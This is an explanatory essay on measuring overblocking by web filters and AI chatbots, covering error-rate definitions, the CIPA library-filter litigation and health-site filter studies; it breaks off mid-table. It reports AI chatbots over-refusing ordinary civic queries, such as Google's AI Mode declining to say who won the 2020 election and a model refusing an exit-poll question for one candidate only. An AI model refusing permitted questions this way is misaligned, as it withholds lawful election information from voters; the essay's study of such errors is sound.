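# Measuring the civic and informational cost of overbroad AI safety filters

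## What overblocking is and how it is counted

Overblocking is the blocking of material that a filter's own rules, or another stated standard, would allow. The opposite error, underblocking, is letting through material the filter is meant to stop. The term "overblocking" comes from the study of web filters, which American schools, libraries and parents began to install in the 1990s, mainly to keep out pornography. Resnick, Hansen and Richardson (2004), in *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software*, cited surveys in which 95% of US schools, 43% of public libraries and a third of teenagers' parents used such software, and they treated some error as inevitable. AI chatbots now make the same error, called over-refusal, when they decline requests that their stated policy, or another stated standard, would allow.

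In 2001, a filter made by N2H2 blocked the website of Kelley Ross, a Libertarian candidate for the California State Assembly, as "Nudity". Judge Becker's opinion for a three-judge federal court, *American Library Association v. United States* (2002), includes the case in a long list of mistaken blocks. On October 27, 2026, a week before the US midterm elections, a social media user posted a screenshot of Google's AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, whose next race is in 2028, was up for reelection. A second screenshot, described in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026), showed it declining to say who won the 2020 presidential election. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reported that Google's separate Gemini app named Joe Biden.

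In both cases, a mechanism built to stop something else withheld lawful, ordinary information about an election from someone who wanted it. Nobody outside the companies could inspect the rules responsible. N2H2 and its competitors treated their block lists as trade secrets. Google attributed the AI Mode refusals to a technical gap, but Molloy points out that nobody outside Google can check that explanation.

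### Two error rates

To count such errors, a tester needs a test corpus, a set of pages or prompts to run through the filter. Each item is either acceptable or forbidden, and the filter either blocks or allows it.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable item** | Overblock (false positive) | Correct |
| **Forbidden item** | Correct | Underblock (false negative) |

The number of overblocks, in the top left cell, means little on its own, so testers divide it by one of two totals. Dividing it by all the acceptable items in the corpus gives the false-positive rate, the chance that an acceptable item is blocked. Dividing it by all the blocked items gives the false-block share, the chance that a given block was a mistake. Resnick and his coauthors called these the "OK-sites overblock rate" and the "blocked-sites overblock rate", but other writers often use "overblocking rate" for either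 one. Becker's opinion used it for the false-block share. In its example, a program searches a database for pictures of dogs and returns 100 pictures, 80 of them correct. In the court's usage, that program's overblocking rate is 20%, no matter how many other animals are in the database.

*Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a survey of filter research for the Brennan Center for Justice, repeats an example from Resnick and his coauthors that shows how far apart the two rates can be. Two filters are each tested on a set of sites that includes 100 acceptable ones. Filter A blocks 99 of the acceptable sites and 99 bad ones. Filter B blocks one acceptable site and one bad one.

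| | Acceptable sites blocked | Acceptable sites allowed | Bad sites blocked | False-block share | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** | 99 | 1 | 99 | 99/198 = 50% | 99/100 = 99% |
| **Filter B** | 1 | 99 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% | 1/100 = 1% |

The two filters have the same false-block share, but filter A blocks almost everything worth reading, while filter B blocks only one such site. The example leaves out the bad sites that got through. If both filters faced the same 99 bad sites, filter B missed 98 of them, so its false-positive rate was low because it blocked hardly anything.

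The false-block share has a further weakness, which is that a tester can move it without touching the filter. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of acceptable items and 90% of forbidden ones. On a corpus of 100 acceptable and 100 forbidden items it makes 5 wrong blocks and 90 right ones, a false-block share of 5/95, or about 5%. Add 900 more acceptable items of the same sort and the wrong blocks rise to 50 while the right ones stay at 90, so the share becomes 50/140, or 36%. With 10,000 acceptable items it is 500/590, or 85%. The false-positive rate is 5% throughout. In general, for a corpus with *a* acceptable and *f* forbidden items, a filter that blocks a fraction *p* of the first and *d* of the second has

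false-block share = *pa* / (*pa* + *df*),

which depends on the mix of the corpus (its base rate of forbidden items) as well as on the filter.

Peacefire's *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* tested the filter SurfWatch on 1,000 .com domains. SurfWatch blocked 51, and Peacefire judged 42 of those blocks to be wrong, which it published as an 82% error rate. That figure is the false-block share, the proportion of blocks that were wrong, but it can be mistaken for the false-positive rate, the proportion of acceptable domains that were blocked. If few pornographic domains slipped past the filter, nearly all of the 1,000 were acceptable, and the false-positive rate was only about 4%. The false-block share helps a parent decide whether to believe a block screen, while the false-positive rate is more useful for estimating how much of the acceptable web the software removes.

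Underblocking can be calculated with the same two denominators. Becker describes a filter tested on 1,010 sites from a library's log, 10 of them pornographic, that misses 2 of the 10 and makes no other mistake. Dividing the 2 misses by the 10 sites the filter should have blocked gives an underblocking rate of 20%, while dividing them by the 1,002 sites it let through gives 0.2%.

The false-positive rate can still be manipulated by changing the mix of items tested. It holds steady only if the added items resemble the old ones. Heins and colleagues observe that a corpus full of educational sites about birth control will produce far more errors than one full of sites about children's toys.

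### How filters and guardrails decide

Many early web filters blocked pages that contained certain words. Net Nanny, SurfWatch, CYBERsitter and Bess all blocked the official site of the House majority leader, Richard "Dick" Armey, because of his nickname. CYBERsitter also blocked an Amnesty International news item because it contained the string "least 21", from a sentence about at least 21 people killed or wounded in Indonesia. Image filters could be just as crude. A National Academies volume describes a program that counted skin-colored pixels and scored a set of 50 pornographic pictures exactly the same as a set of 50 pictures of faces.

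The filters in the library case compared each requested address with a list. According to Becker's opinion, the companies built their lists by first collecting addresses from keyword searches, links in directories and their customers' access logs. They then sorted the addresses into categories, using both human reviewers and software that weighted words by how well they had separated a set of already labeled documents. Each company had between eight and a few dozen reviewers, while the web was growing by about 1.5 million pages a day.

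Filtering companies had too few reviewers, so they took shortcuts. They applied the label on a site's root address to every page beneath it, which the court called inheritance. They could also label a whole site based on one part of it. N2H2 put all of Salon.com, a news and culture magazine, under "Sex, Profanity" because of one regular column. Some lists worked by numeric internet address, and since a hosting service could keep hundreds of thousands of unrelated sites at a single address, one entry could block them all. Companies rarely rechecked pages after labeling them, so a site could keep its old category after changing owners.

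Better engineering could reduce both overblocking and underblocking, but it could not remove the trade-off between them. Becker wrote that a filter with one pornographic site on its list would never overblock but would miss nearly everything it should block, while a filter that allowed only the Sesame Street site would never underblock. Useful filters fall between these extremes, and a looser criterion for blocking catches more of the intended material but also blocks more acceptable material.

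The equivalent term for AI systems is guardrail, which covers any mechanism, inside the model or around it, that limits what the system will answer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of chatbots during the 2024 elections, divides guardrails into "passive" moderation, which is further training of the model itself, and "active" moderation, which is a separate layer that stops a reply. Passive moderation includes trained refusal, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples until it declines certain requests in its own words. Active moderation includes classifiers, which are separate programs that score the user's prompt or the model's draft reply for risk. When the score is too high, a fixed message replaces the answer.

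Blocking a whole topic is less precise. Before the many elections of 2024, Google restricted election questions in Gemini, which replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and sent users to Google Search, according to the technology site 9to5Google. Microsoft's Copilot gave a similar stock reply, and Stanusch and colleagues inferred from the code of its web page that an extra layer was blocking election prompts. Operators can also place standing instructions before every conversation, such as telling the model not to discuss candidates. How much the model then refuses depends on how broadly it interprets the instruction.

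Outsiders often cannot tell which mechanism produced a refusal, but comparing answers across locations can help. Journalists who reached AI Mode through connections in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada got straight answers about 2020, according to Molloy, and one writing from Britain got Biden's name until she switched her connection to the United States. The system could evidently produce the answer, which suggests a rule or setting for American users rather than a gap in what the model had learned.

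Chatbots are harder to test than address lists because they can answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time, so a single trial is weak evidence. In their large automated test, Stanusch and colleagues gave Copilot each prompt twice. With more repetitions, a tester can record how often the chatbot refuses each prompt, rather than only whether it does.

### What counts as a block

A web filter shows either the page or a denial screen, but a chatbot can fail to help in more ways. A civic query is a question about voting, elections, candidates, laws, public services or how government works. The following are possible replies to one such query, in which the user asks who is running for governor.

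| Outcome | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Full answer | Every declared candidate |
| Partial answer | Some of the candidates, with no hint that there are others |
| Redirection | No names, and a link to the state election site |
| Refusal | A statement that the chatbot cannot discuss this |
| Error message | A notice that something went wrong |
| Wrong answer | The name of somebody who is not running |

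Some replies fit more than one category. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of election predictions, quotes a reply in which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declined to predict exit polls for Kamala Harris and then recommended nonpartisan sources. The model did not refuse the same request about Donald Trump. A tester can record separately whether the chatbot supplied the information and whether it referred the user to a source that would.

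States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries by a US election-policy group, comes close to this. The group coded accuracy, completeness and referral to the official state site separately. Partway through the study, bare lists of links replaced Google's summaries for many election questions. The lists contained no statement of refusal, so a count of refusals alone would have missed the change. The group advised voters that "a list of links is not an answer." Redirection is the right response in one case in the data, where a chatbot cannot name the nearest polling place because it does not know the voter's address. The honest response is then to send the voter to the state's lookup tool.

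A refusal rate doesn't include wrong answers, so they need a separate count. ChatGPT wrongly told Stanusch and colleagues that no member state made voting in European elections compulsory. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That figure doesn't separate the two, though an outdated answer can send a voter to the polls on the wrong day. After a refusal, a voter at least knows to look elsewhere, and any estimate of the harm refusals do should account for that.

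The reported false-positive rate can depend more on which responses a tester counts as blocks than on which chatbot is tested. In a hypothetical test, 100 acceptable civic queries produce 60 full answers, 15 partial answers, 10 redirections, 8 refusals, 2 error messages and 5 wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 8% if only refusals count as blocks. Adding redirections raises it to 18%, then adding error messages raises it to 20%, and adding partial answers raises it to 35%.

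### Acceptable by whose standard

Every rate so far has assumed that someone can say which items are acceptable. For web filters in American libraries, there were at least three possible standards. The first was the Children's Internet Protection Act, the federal law at issue before Becker's court, which covered only images, namely obscenity, child pornography and, for minors, images harmful to them. The second was the filter companies' own categories, which were broader and included text, "tasteless" humor and simple nudity. The third was what a library's patrons needed.

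David Biek, head librarian at the main branch of the Tacoma Public Library, drew a random sample of 786 from the 3,733 blocks that the filter Cyber Patrol had made in his library in October 2000, and judged each page by two standards. He found that 2% of the blocks were wrong by Cyber Patrol's own category definitions and 4% were wrong by the library's policy on internet use, a difference due entirely to the standard. The court thought the rate would have been higher still under the federal definitions for adults, which are narrower than either. Biek kept neither his raw data nor copies of the pages, so nobody could check his judgments. In a study of school filters, the digital-rights group EFF (2003) counted both pages that the software had miscategorized and pages that it had categorized correctly but that did not merit blocking. Better software can fix the first sort of error, but fixing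 the second requires a different policy.

The standard matters even more for chatbots, because companies have changed theirs. Under a rule that bars every election question, refusing to say who won in 2020 is correct. No election question in the corpus is then acceptable, so the false-positive rate has no denominator. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets the opposite standard. It says people asking about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses", and it includes when, where and how to vote among the questions a model should answer well. Under that standard, the same refusal is always an error. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes feeding registration deadlines and voting locations directly into ChatGPT, which makes refusing questions on those subjects hard to defend as policy. Google's *How we’re supporting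 the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* prohibits content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote. A correct answer complies with this rule, but an outdated one may violate it.

Researchers also apply their own standards, sometimes without saying so. Stanusch and colleagues regard a chatbot that blocks more election prompts as performing better, since they are concerned about misinformation and made-to-order propaganda. A researcher worried about voters who cannot get an answer would draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. Neither view is mistaken, but refusal rates from different studies can be compared only if the studies define an acceptable question in the same way.

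### Pages are not interchangeable

Heins and colleagues doubted that any percentage could adequately measure overblocking. One estimate put the web at more than 11.5 billion indexable pages in January 2005, so even a 1% error rate could mean millions of wrongly blocked sites. Their deeper objection was that a rate treats web pages as interchangeable. If a filter blocks 1% of health education sites, the other 99% may not be adequate substitutes, because sites differ in author, viewpoint and content, and the blocked one may be the one a reader needs. Its publisher also gains nothing when other people's sites still load. They held that "even one wrongly blocked site constitutes censorship", and thought the most useful research catalogs what filters actually block.

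The objection is strong where a page has no equivalent, as with Kelley Ross's campaign site. A voter who got the "Nudity" screen could perhaps read about the candidate elsewhere, but could not read the candidate's own case. The objection is weaker for plain facts such as a registration deadline. If a chatbot refuses to answer, a voter may find the deadline in a minute, since every correct page gives the same date. Substitution here means finding the information elsewhere in time to use it, and a tester can investigate whether that happens.

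The objection goes too far as an argument against counting. If all that matters is that one wrongful block is censorship, filter A and filter B deserve the same verdict, even though one blocks 99 acceptable sites and the other blocks one. A catalog of mistakes cannot separate them either, because it omits the total number of acceptable sites tested. The objection does imply that an average over a whole corpus can hide a serious loss in one part of it. A filter that blocks 1% of all acceptable pages may block a third of those on a single subject, and a tester would learn this only by reporting the rate for each subject and publishing the list of blocked items behind it.

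## Library filters examined in court, 2001 to 2003

In 2000, about 7% of American public libraries with internet access made adults use a filter. Congress set out to raise that number with the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), passed in December 2000, which made filtering a condition of two federal subsidies. One was the E-rate, a discount of 20% to 90% on internet service that varied with how poor and how rural a library's area was. The other was grants under the Library Services and Technology Act. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States et al. v. American Library Association, Inc., et al* (2003), put the discounts to libraries at $58.5 million in the year to June 2002 and the grants at more than $149 million in fiscal year 2002.

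A library that took the money had to run a filter on all its computers with internet access. The Federal Communications Commission decided that this included computers only staff used. The filter had to block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images "harmful to minors" for people under 17. Librarians could switch it off for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes", but under the E-rate only for adults. The outcome of the case depended heavily on that exception.

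The American Library Association, several library systems, individual patrons and website publishers sued. A three-judge court heard 20 witnesses over eight days in the spring of 2002, mostly about what filters could and could not do. The government argued that filters only had to catch the great bulk of pornography, and the plaintiffs argued that no filter could do so without also blocking a large amount of lawful material. Becker and his two colleagues used the test most favorable to the government, under which the Act was invalid only if no library could comply without violating its patrons' First Amendment rights. To strike it down, they therefore needed a finding about filters in general, rather than about one bad product.

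### Counting blocks in library logs

The court thought the hardest part of measuring a filter was choosing which pages to test. Two witnesses avoided this choice by using logs of the pages library patrons had tried to open. The government hired one of them, Cory Finnell, a consultant who had spent more than a year building a reporting tool for the filter company N2H2. He studied three libraries.

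| Library | Filter | Period in 2001 | Blocked sites judged | Wrongly blocked | False-block share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tacoma, Washington** | Cyber Patrol | August | 836 | 53 | 6.34% | 4.69% to 7.99% |
| **Westerville, Ohio** | Websense | October 1 to 3 | 185 | 27 | 14.59% | 9.51% to 19.68% |
| **Greenville, South Carolina** | N2H2 | August 2 to 15 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.41% | 4.33% to 6.55% |

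Finnell and three helpers, two of them temporary employees, opened each blocked site and compared it with the filter company's definition of the category. In Greenville they examined 1,674 sites, but the correct and incorrect blocks add up to 1,607. The other 67 sites had probably gone offline, since Finnell dropped 59 Tacoma sites for that reason. If all 67 had been blocked incorrectly, Greenville's error rate would be 9.2%.

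These percentages are false-block shares, not false-positive rates. Tacoma logged only its blocks, so nobody could calculate a false-positive rate there. Westerville and Greenville logged everything, but Becker doesn't say how many distinct sites patrons visited. Greenville's log grew by more than 500,000 records a day. One site can produce many records, but at that volume, 87 wrongly blocked sites in two weeks suggest a false-positive rate well below 5%.

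The court treated Finnell's figures as minimums and thought they "greatly understate" the true rates. Its strongest reason was that he had judged the blocks by the libraries' standard, not by CIPA's. The three libraries had set their filters to block full nudity and sexually explicit material, far more than CIPA covered for adults, so many blocks that Finnell counted as correct were mistakes under the Act. On cross-examination, the plaintiffs showed him screenshots of sites he had counted as properly blocked, and he admitted that they contained only harmless material. He replied that the sites must have changed since his review, but nobody could check this because he had saved no copies of the pages.

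The court's other two reasons are weaker. One was that patrons knew about the filters and may have avoided borderline sites. But patrons who gave up looking for pornography would also have produced fewer correct blocks, which raises the share of blocks that were wrong. The other was that Finnell counted repeat visits only once. He reduced the 2,812 requests that Tacoma's filter had blocked to 895 distinct sites, then dropped the 59 he could not open. Counting each site once understates the number of wrongful blocks, but not necessarily their share of all blocks, because patrons may have returned more often to pornographic sites than to others.

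The court noticed a discrepancy between Biek's and Finnell's results and left it open. David Biek, the Tacoma librarian, had found that 2% of blocks were wrong by Cyber Patrol's definitions and 4% by his library's policy. Ten months later, in the same library with the same categories switched on, Finnell found 6.34% wrong by Cyber Patrol's definitions. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Biek gave a margin of error of 3.11 points, but that is the margin for a share near 50%, and for a share of 2% his sample of 786 gives a margin of about 0.9 points. The results may differ because Biek sampled individual refusals and Finnell counted sites. If patrons had requested each of Finnell's 53 wrongly blocked sites only once, those sites would account for 53 of 2,812 refusals, or 1.9%, almost exactly Biek's figure. Nobody ran this check on the log itself, and the two men may also have judged pages differently.

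A block in Tacoma was also milder than elsewhere. The library's own browser hid the pictures on a blocked site but still showed the text, according to a supplementary filing by the ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represented some of the plaintiffs. A patron could still have read a candidate's platform, for example, but could not have seen any of a site with only pictures, audio or video.

Log-based sampling tests pages that patrons chose, so the researcher cannot bias the selection, an advantage the court recognized. It also weights each kind of page by how often patrons request it. But it covers only the people, places and weeks in the log. Westerville's software overwrote old records, so Finnell had only three days of data from that library. All his logs date from 2001, a year without a federal general election, so they probably contain few searches for candidates.

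According to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Joint Proposed Findings of Fact*, which was written to persuade the court, Finnell conceded in testimony that if every library installed filters, they would wrongly block millions of patrons' attempts to get information each year.

### Lists chosen by hand

Each side also offered a test on websites its expert had picked. The plaintiffs' expert, Chris Hunter, a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, tested 200 pages or sites: 50 random pages from one search engine, 50 results from searches for popular terms such as "hotmail" and "MP3", and 100 sites he selected himself. The last group included organizations that had opposed earlier internet censorship laws, along with political, religious, gambling, hate-speech and abortion sites.

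Chris Lemmons of eTesting Laboratories, who testified for the government, made two lists, one of material that filters should block and one of acceptable material that they might confuse with pornography. He compiled the first by typing explicit phrases into Google and following links until he had 197 sites, and the second by searching for terms such as "breast feeding", "safe sex" and "anal cancer".

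The court gave both studies little weight because their lists were neither random nor similar to what library patrons read. This is a sound objection to using them to estimate an average error rate. The objection does not apply to Hunter's 50 random pages, but in a sample that small, a single mistake changes the rate by two percentage points. Lemmons's list of sensitive sites could still have shown how often a filter fails on acceptable pages that resemble pornography. The ACLU's findings mention one such failure from his test, in which Cyber Patrol and SmartFilter both blocked Sex Respect, a program that teaches abstinence.

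### Half a million addresses

Benjamin Edelman, then a student at Harvard and a systems administrator at its Berkman Center for Internet and Society, looked for mistakes on a larger scale. *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*, from October 2001, describes his method, which compared the filters' categories with those in Yahoo's directory of websites. If Yahoo listed a site under "Government" and a filter listed it under "Sex", one of them was probably wrong. Edelman thought it was usually the filter, because Yahoo's categories were open to public correction and the filter companies' lists were secret.

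Edelman collected addresses from Yahoo categories that had nothing to do with sex. When a filter blocked some of them, he asked Google for "related" sites and added those too. The plaintiffs' lawyers told him to include or leave out particular sites. The final list had more than 500,000 addresses. Between February and October 2001, an automated program requested each one through Cyber Patrol, N2H2, SmartFilter and Websense, with only their sexual categories switched on. It found 6,777 pages that were blocked by at least one of the four filters. Unlike Finnell and Biek, Edelman saved a copy of almost every blocked page within two days, so that others could check what the filter had blocked.

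The filters often blocked different pages. N2H2 blocked 4,961 of the pages, Websense 2,188, Cyber Patrol 1,982 and SmartFilter 1,590, but only 398 were blocked by all four. Rival companies looking for the same kind of material should agree more often than that about real pornography, so the small overlap suggests that many of the blocks were errors.

To find out how many, the plaintiffs asked Joseph Janes, who taught library science at the University of Washington. He drew a random sample of 859 pages from the list and recruited 16 reviewers, mostly current or former students at his school. One reviewer did not finish, which cut the sample to 699. In the first round, two people looked at each page and judged whether a librarian would want it in the library or would refer a patron to it. Both said yes to 243 pages. Five more experienced reviewers then examined the other 456, approved 231,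 rejected 165 and could not find 60. Across both rounds, reviewers approved 474 of the 699 pages, or 67.8%.

The government objected that the procedure favored approval, because two early votes in favor settled the matter while a vote against led to another review. The court accepted this criticism as fair. Janes also measured usefulness, which is not what the filters claimed to judge, so a dull but harmless page could fail his test and a frank page about sex could pass it. The total also includes the 60 missing pages, and excluding them raises the share to 74%. The court allowed for all this by drawing a looser conclusion than Janes did, finding that the list contained "at least a few thousand" mistakes by any of the standards in the case.

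Edelman's numbers also allow a rough estimate that the court did not make. The four filters together blocked at most 1.4% of his addresses. If about two thirds of those blocks were wrong, the filters wrongly blocked about 0.9% of a list made up almost entirely of acceptable pages. This is close to a false-positive rate. It is far below Finnell's 5% to 15%, but the two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Edelman added pages similar to ones already blocked, which raises the estimate, and filter companies may have checked popular directory listings more carefully than obscure pages, which would lower it.

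For the same reason, nobody can extrapolate the rate to the two billion pages then on the indexable web. The court estimated only a lower bound, finding that each filter wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages. It reasoned that Edelman had tested one page in 4,000, so many more mistakes had to exist even if he had tested the pages most likely to be wrongly blocked.

### The 93% inference

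In October 2001 Edelman put the blocked pages online, in *Sites Blocked by Internet Filtering Programs*. According to his server records, someone at SurfControl, the maker of Cyber Patrol, visited. When he tested the pages again in early 2002, Cyber Patrol still blocked only 7.16% of those it had blocked before. Becker took this as an admission and inferred that the company had judged 93% of all 6,777 pages, or 6,302, to be wrongly blocked.

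The arithmetic does not support this. Edelman (2002), in *Supplemental Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*, found that Cyber Patrol had originally blocked 1,942 of the pages on the list, slightly fewer than he had counted in his earlier report. It still blocked 139 of them, so it had released 1,803. It could not have released the other 4,835 pages on the list, because it had never blocked them. The mistake seems to come from the plaintiffs, because the ACLU made the same inference in nearly the same words in its proposed findings, 12 paragraphs after giving the number of pages that Cyber Patrol had blocked.

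Even the 1,803 pages are uncertain evidence of error. A company embarrassed by a public list could have unblocked every page on it without reviewing any of them, and Edelman's figures fit that explanation at least as well as they fit a careful review. Cyber Patrol had blocked 131 of the pages that Janes's team judged useful. It still blocked 8 of them (6.1%) in the retest, close to the 7.2% of all its earlier blocks that remained. In the same retest, it also blocked 637 pages on the list that it had previously allowed, which is unlikely if the company had decided that 93% of the list was harmless.

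The error did not decide the case, since Janes's sample supports an estimate of several thousand wrong blocks even without the Cyber Patrol data. But it does make the top of the plaintiffs' proposed range of 4,300 to 6,300 pages worthless. The retest was more informative about the other filters. About four or five months after Edelman had published the addresses, N2H2 still blocked 55% of the pages it had blocked before, and Websense still blocked 76%.

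### Blocked civic pages

Edelman's list included the sites of several people in local politics. N2H2 labeled as "Nudity" the sites of Kelley Ross, the California Assembly candidate, and Bob Coughlin, a selectman (a member of the town's governing board) in Dedham, Massachusetts. Websense filed a directory of government and politics in Adams County, Pennsylvania, under "Sex". N2H2 also blocked the site of Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, as "Nudity". It blocked a Danish site against the American death penalty and a site promoting federalism in Uganda as "Pornography". The court could find no pattern in these errors and often could not tell what had caused them.

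Edelman counted 64 blocked pages that Yahoo listed under "Government", 87 under "Health" and 2,853 under "Business and Economy". He did not report how many pages he tested in each category, so these counts do not show which subject was blocked at the highest rate. If he tested few government pages, 64 could be a large share of them.

The blocks he found were also only potential, since a program had requested the pages and perhaps no library patron ever did. Two examples in the ACLU's findings come from working libraries. Finnell's Westerville log included a Websense block on a short biography of former vice president Al Gore. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, the public library's N2H2 filter blocked the Republican National Committee's page. A voter could easily read about either subject elsewhere. Coughlin's site and the Adams County directory were probably harder to replace, because fewer people write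 about town boards and county politics.

Two candidates for Congress, Wayne Parker of Mississippi and Jeffrey Pollock of Oregon, were among the plaintiffs, and Edelman found that at least one filter blocked each of their sites. This is poor evidence that the filters made errors, because he tested the plaintiffs' own sites with every available category switched on, including Cyber Patrol's "Government & Politics".

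### Asking a librarian

In May 2002 the court struck down the library provisions of CIPA. The government's main answer to the evidence of overblocking had been the disabling clause, under which a patron could ask a librarian to remove a mistaken block. The court was willing to assume that librarians could lawfully grant every such request from an adult, but it still found the remedy inadequate because many patrons would not ask and those who did would have to wait.

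The court had direct evidence that staff at the libraries the government had offered as examples sometimes took between a day and a week to decide whether to unblock a page. They usually judged a page by whether it suited children, even when an adult had asked for it. Many libraries limited patrons to an hour or less online each day, so requesting a page could take longer than reading it.

The evidence that patrons were reluctant to ask for unblocking was less direct. Emmalyn Rood had researched her sexual identity at a library when she was 13, and Mark Brown had looked up breast surgery for his mother. Both testified that they would not have asked a librarian to turn off a filter, but neither had faced that choice. The court also cited how few requests libraries received. Fulton County, Indiana, had about six a year, Westerville fewer than ten since 1999, and Greenville 28 since August 2000.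 Finnell had found 87 wrongly blocked sites in Greenville in two weeks. At that rate, the filter would have made more than 3,000 wrong blocks in the 19 months before the trial, counting a site again in each two-week period. Patrons would have asked about fewer than one in a hundred of them.

The court attributed this silence to embarrassment and a wish for privacy. But some patrons may not have cared much about the page, or may have found another search result that did just as well. The two explanations imply very different amounts of harm from the filters. Tacoma's library let patrons send requests without giving a name, so a much higher number of requests there would have pointed to embarrassment, but Becker gives no count. The plaintiffs added that Tacoma's patrons had reason to doubt their anonymity, since the library twice warned them not to expect privacy.

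In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. No justice disputed that filters block harmless pages. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four of the six, compared filtering to the selection of books. He reasoned that a library that excludes pornography from its print collection may also block it online, and that it does not owe web publishers a forum. He wrote that "the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled" removed any constitutional difficulty that wrong blocks might raise. He relied on an assurance from the Solicitor General, the government's advocate, that patrons would not have to explain their requests. He answered the evidence about embarrassment by saying that the Constitution does not protect library patrons from it.

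Justices Kennedy and Breyer cast the other two votes, and both relied on unblocking being easy. Kennedy thought there was little to the case if a librarian would lift the block for an adult "without significant delay". He did not consider the district court's remark about waits of several days a formal finding, and he left room for a later suit against any library that could not or would not unblock sites. Breyer thought that asking for a website to be unblocked was no greater burden than asking for a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan.

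Justice Stevens answered in dissent that a patron who cannot see a page is unlikely to know whether it is worth requesting. He compared the law to a rule requiring libraries to keep much of their collection in unmarked, locked rooms. His point is strongest for people who are browsing, since somebody who types in a candidate's address knows what is missing. Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, doubted that adults could easily get pages unblocked. Under the statute a library "may" unblock a page but does not have to, and the Federal Communications Commission had declined to make rules on this. Souter said he would not have dissented if adults could get an unfiltered terminal just by asking.

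### The cost of a block that can be lifted

The justices were disagreeing about different parts of the same cost. Suppose that a wrongly blocked page is worth *V* to a patron who gets it in time. Let *s* be the chance of substitution, *q* the chance that the patron asks for the page, *t* the chance that the library then opens it in time, and *h* the trouble of asking. If the chances are independent, the expected loss from one wrong block is

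(1 − *s*)(1 − *qt*)*V* + *qh*.

Breyer's comparison with closed stacks is an argument that *h* is small. Kennedy's condition requires *t* to be close to 1. The district court's evidence about embarrassment concerns *q*, which matters most when few people ask. In a hypothetical library, a filter wrongly blocks patrons 1,000 times, half the patrons find the information elsewhere, and staff open 80% of requested pages in time. If every patron asks, 100 go without the information. If one in a hundred asks, as in the rough Greenville calculation, 496 go without it, compared with 500 if staff unblocked nothing.

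These terms take different values for civic pages. A candidate's website is not embarrassing to read, but the denial screen may still lower *q* by labeling the page "Nudity" or "Pornography", since a patron has to take that label to the librarian's desk. Timing is the more serious problem. A page about a local race is of little use after election day, and a library that needs a week to decide cannot help somebody who asks on the Friday before. Breyer's comparison to interlibrary loan is a poor one because most borrowed books are still useful a week later.

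Some library users were less able than others to go online elsewhere. According to the ACLU's findings, about 10% of American internet users went online at public libraries in 2001, but the share was 20% among those with household incomes below $15,000. Most library users could also get online at home, work or school, but about 19% of Black library users and 13% of white ones could not. According to the ACLU's account of the trial, the director of the library in Portland, Oregon, testified that half of the cardholders had no internet at home.

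The formula leaves out the publisher's loss. A candidate whose site is blocked loses every reader who gives up on reaching it, including those who find a good substitute on an opponent's site. Stevens raised the interests of publishers, and Rehnquist replied that libraries do not provide internet access for the sake of people who publish websites. That may settle the constitutional question, but the candidate's loss is still part of the harm the filter does.

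It also leaves out how one request can benefit other people. When a library permanently unblocks a page, every later patron gains, but only the first has to go to the trouble of asking. Even patrons who feel no embarrassment may therefore make too few requests. Edelman's published list did far more to correct errors. Greenville's patrons made 28 requests in 19 months, while Cyber Patrol released about 1,800 pages within five months of the list's publication. Publishing the list worked only where the company chose to act, and N2H2 and Websense left most of their blocks in place.

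## Health information behind pornography filters, 2001 to 2002

Edelman's list of blocked pages gave no error rate for health or any other subject. In 2001 and 2002, three other teams sorted harmless sites by topic and reported the percentage of sites in each topic that the filters blocked. All three found disparate impact, which is any difference in error rates between topics, languages or groups of users, intended or not.

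The most detailed of these tests appeared in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002, while the library case was before the Supreme Court. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, focused on teenagers. More than 70% of Americans aged 15 to 17 said they had looked up health information online, and about 40% said they had looked up a sexual-health topic such as birth control or HIV. The Associated Press' *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites* reports that the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy charity, paid $200,000 for the study. The foundation published sexual-health information itself and wanted to know how much of it students and library patrons could not reach.

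### Simulating a teenager's searches

The researchers took popular search terms from the logs of the search companies Overture and Excite. They chose six terms in each of four health categories: topics unrelated to sex, such as diabetes; topics involving sexual body parts, such as breast cancer; sexual health, such as preventing pregnancy; and controversial topics, such as abortion. They added six terms for pornography and entered all 30 into six search engines popular with teenagers. The health searches returned 3,206 results and the pornography searches 781.

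Two raters classified these sites as health information (2,467), pornography (516) or neither (1,004). Each rater reviewed 60% of the sites, so both reviewed about a fifth of them. They counted a site as pornography only if it showed genitals or a sexual act, seemed meant to arouse, and had no apparent educational or scientific purpose.

This procedure avoids much of what the library court disliked about hand-picked lists, because the terms came from real users and the sites from search engines. But no teenagers took part, and the researchers gave each health category a quarter of the terms. A different share of searches on sex would have changed the average error rate.

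The researchers ran the sites through six filters common in schools and libraries, including N2H2, Websense and SmartFilter, at three levels of strictness. They also tested AOL's parental controls for home use at two levels, with similar results. A second set contained 586 health sites recommended for teenagers in the Yahoo and Google directories.

| Setting | What the filter had to block | Health sites blocked, from searches | Health sites blocked, recommended | Pornography blocked |
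|---|---|---|---|---|
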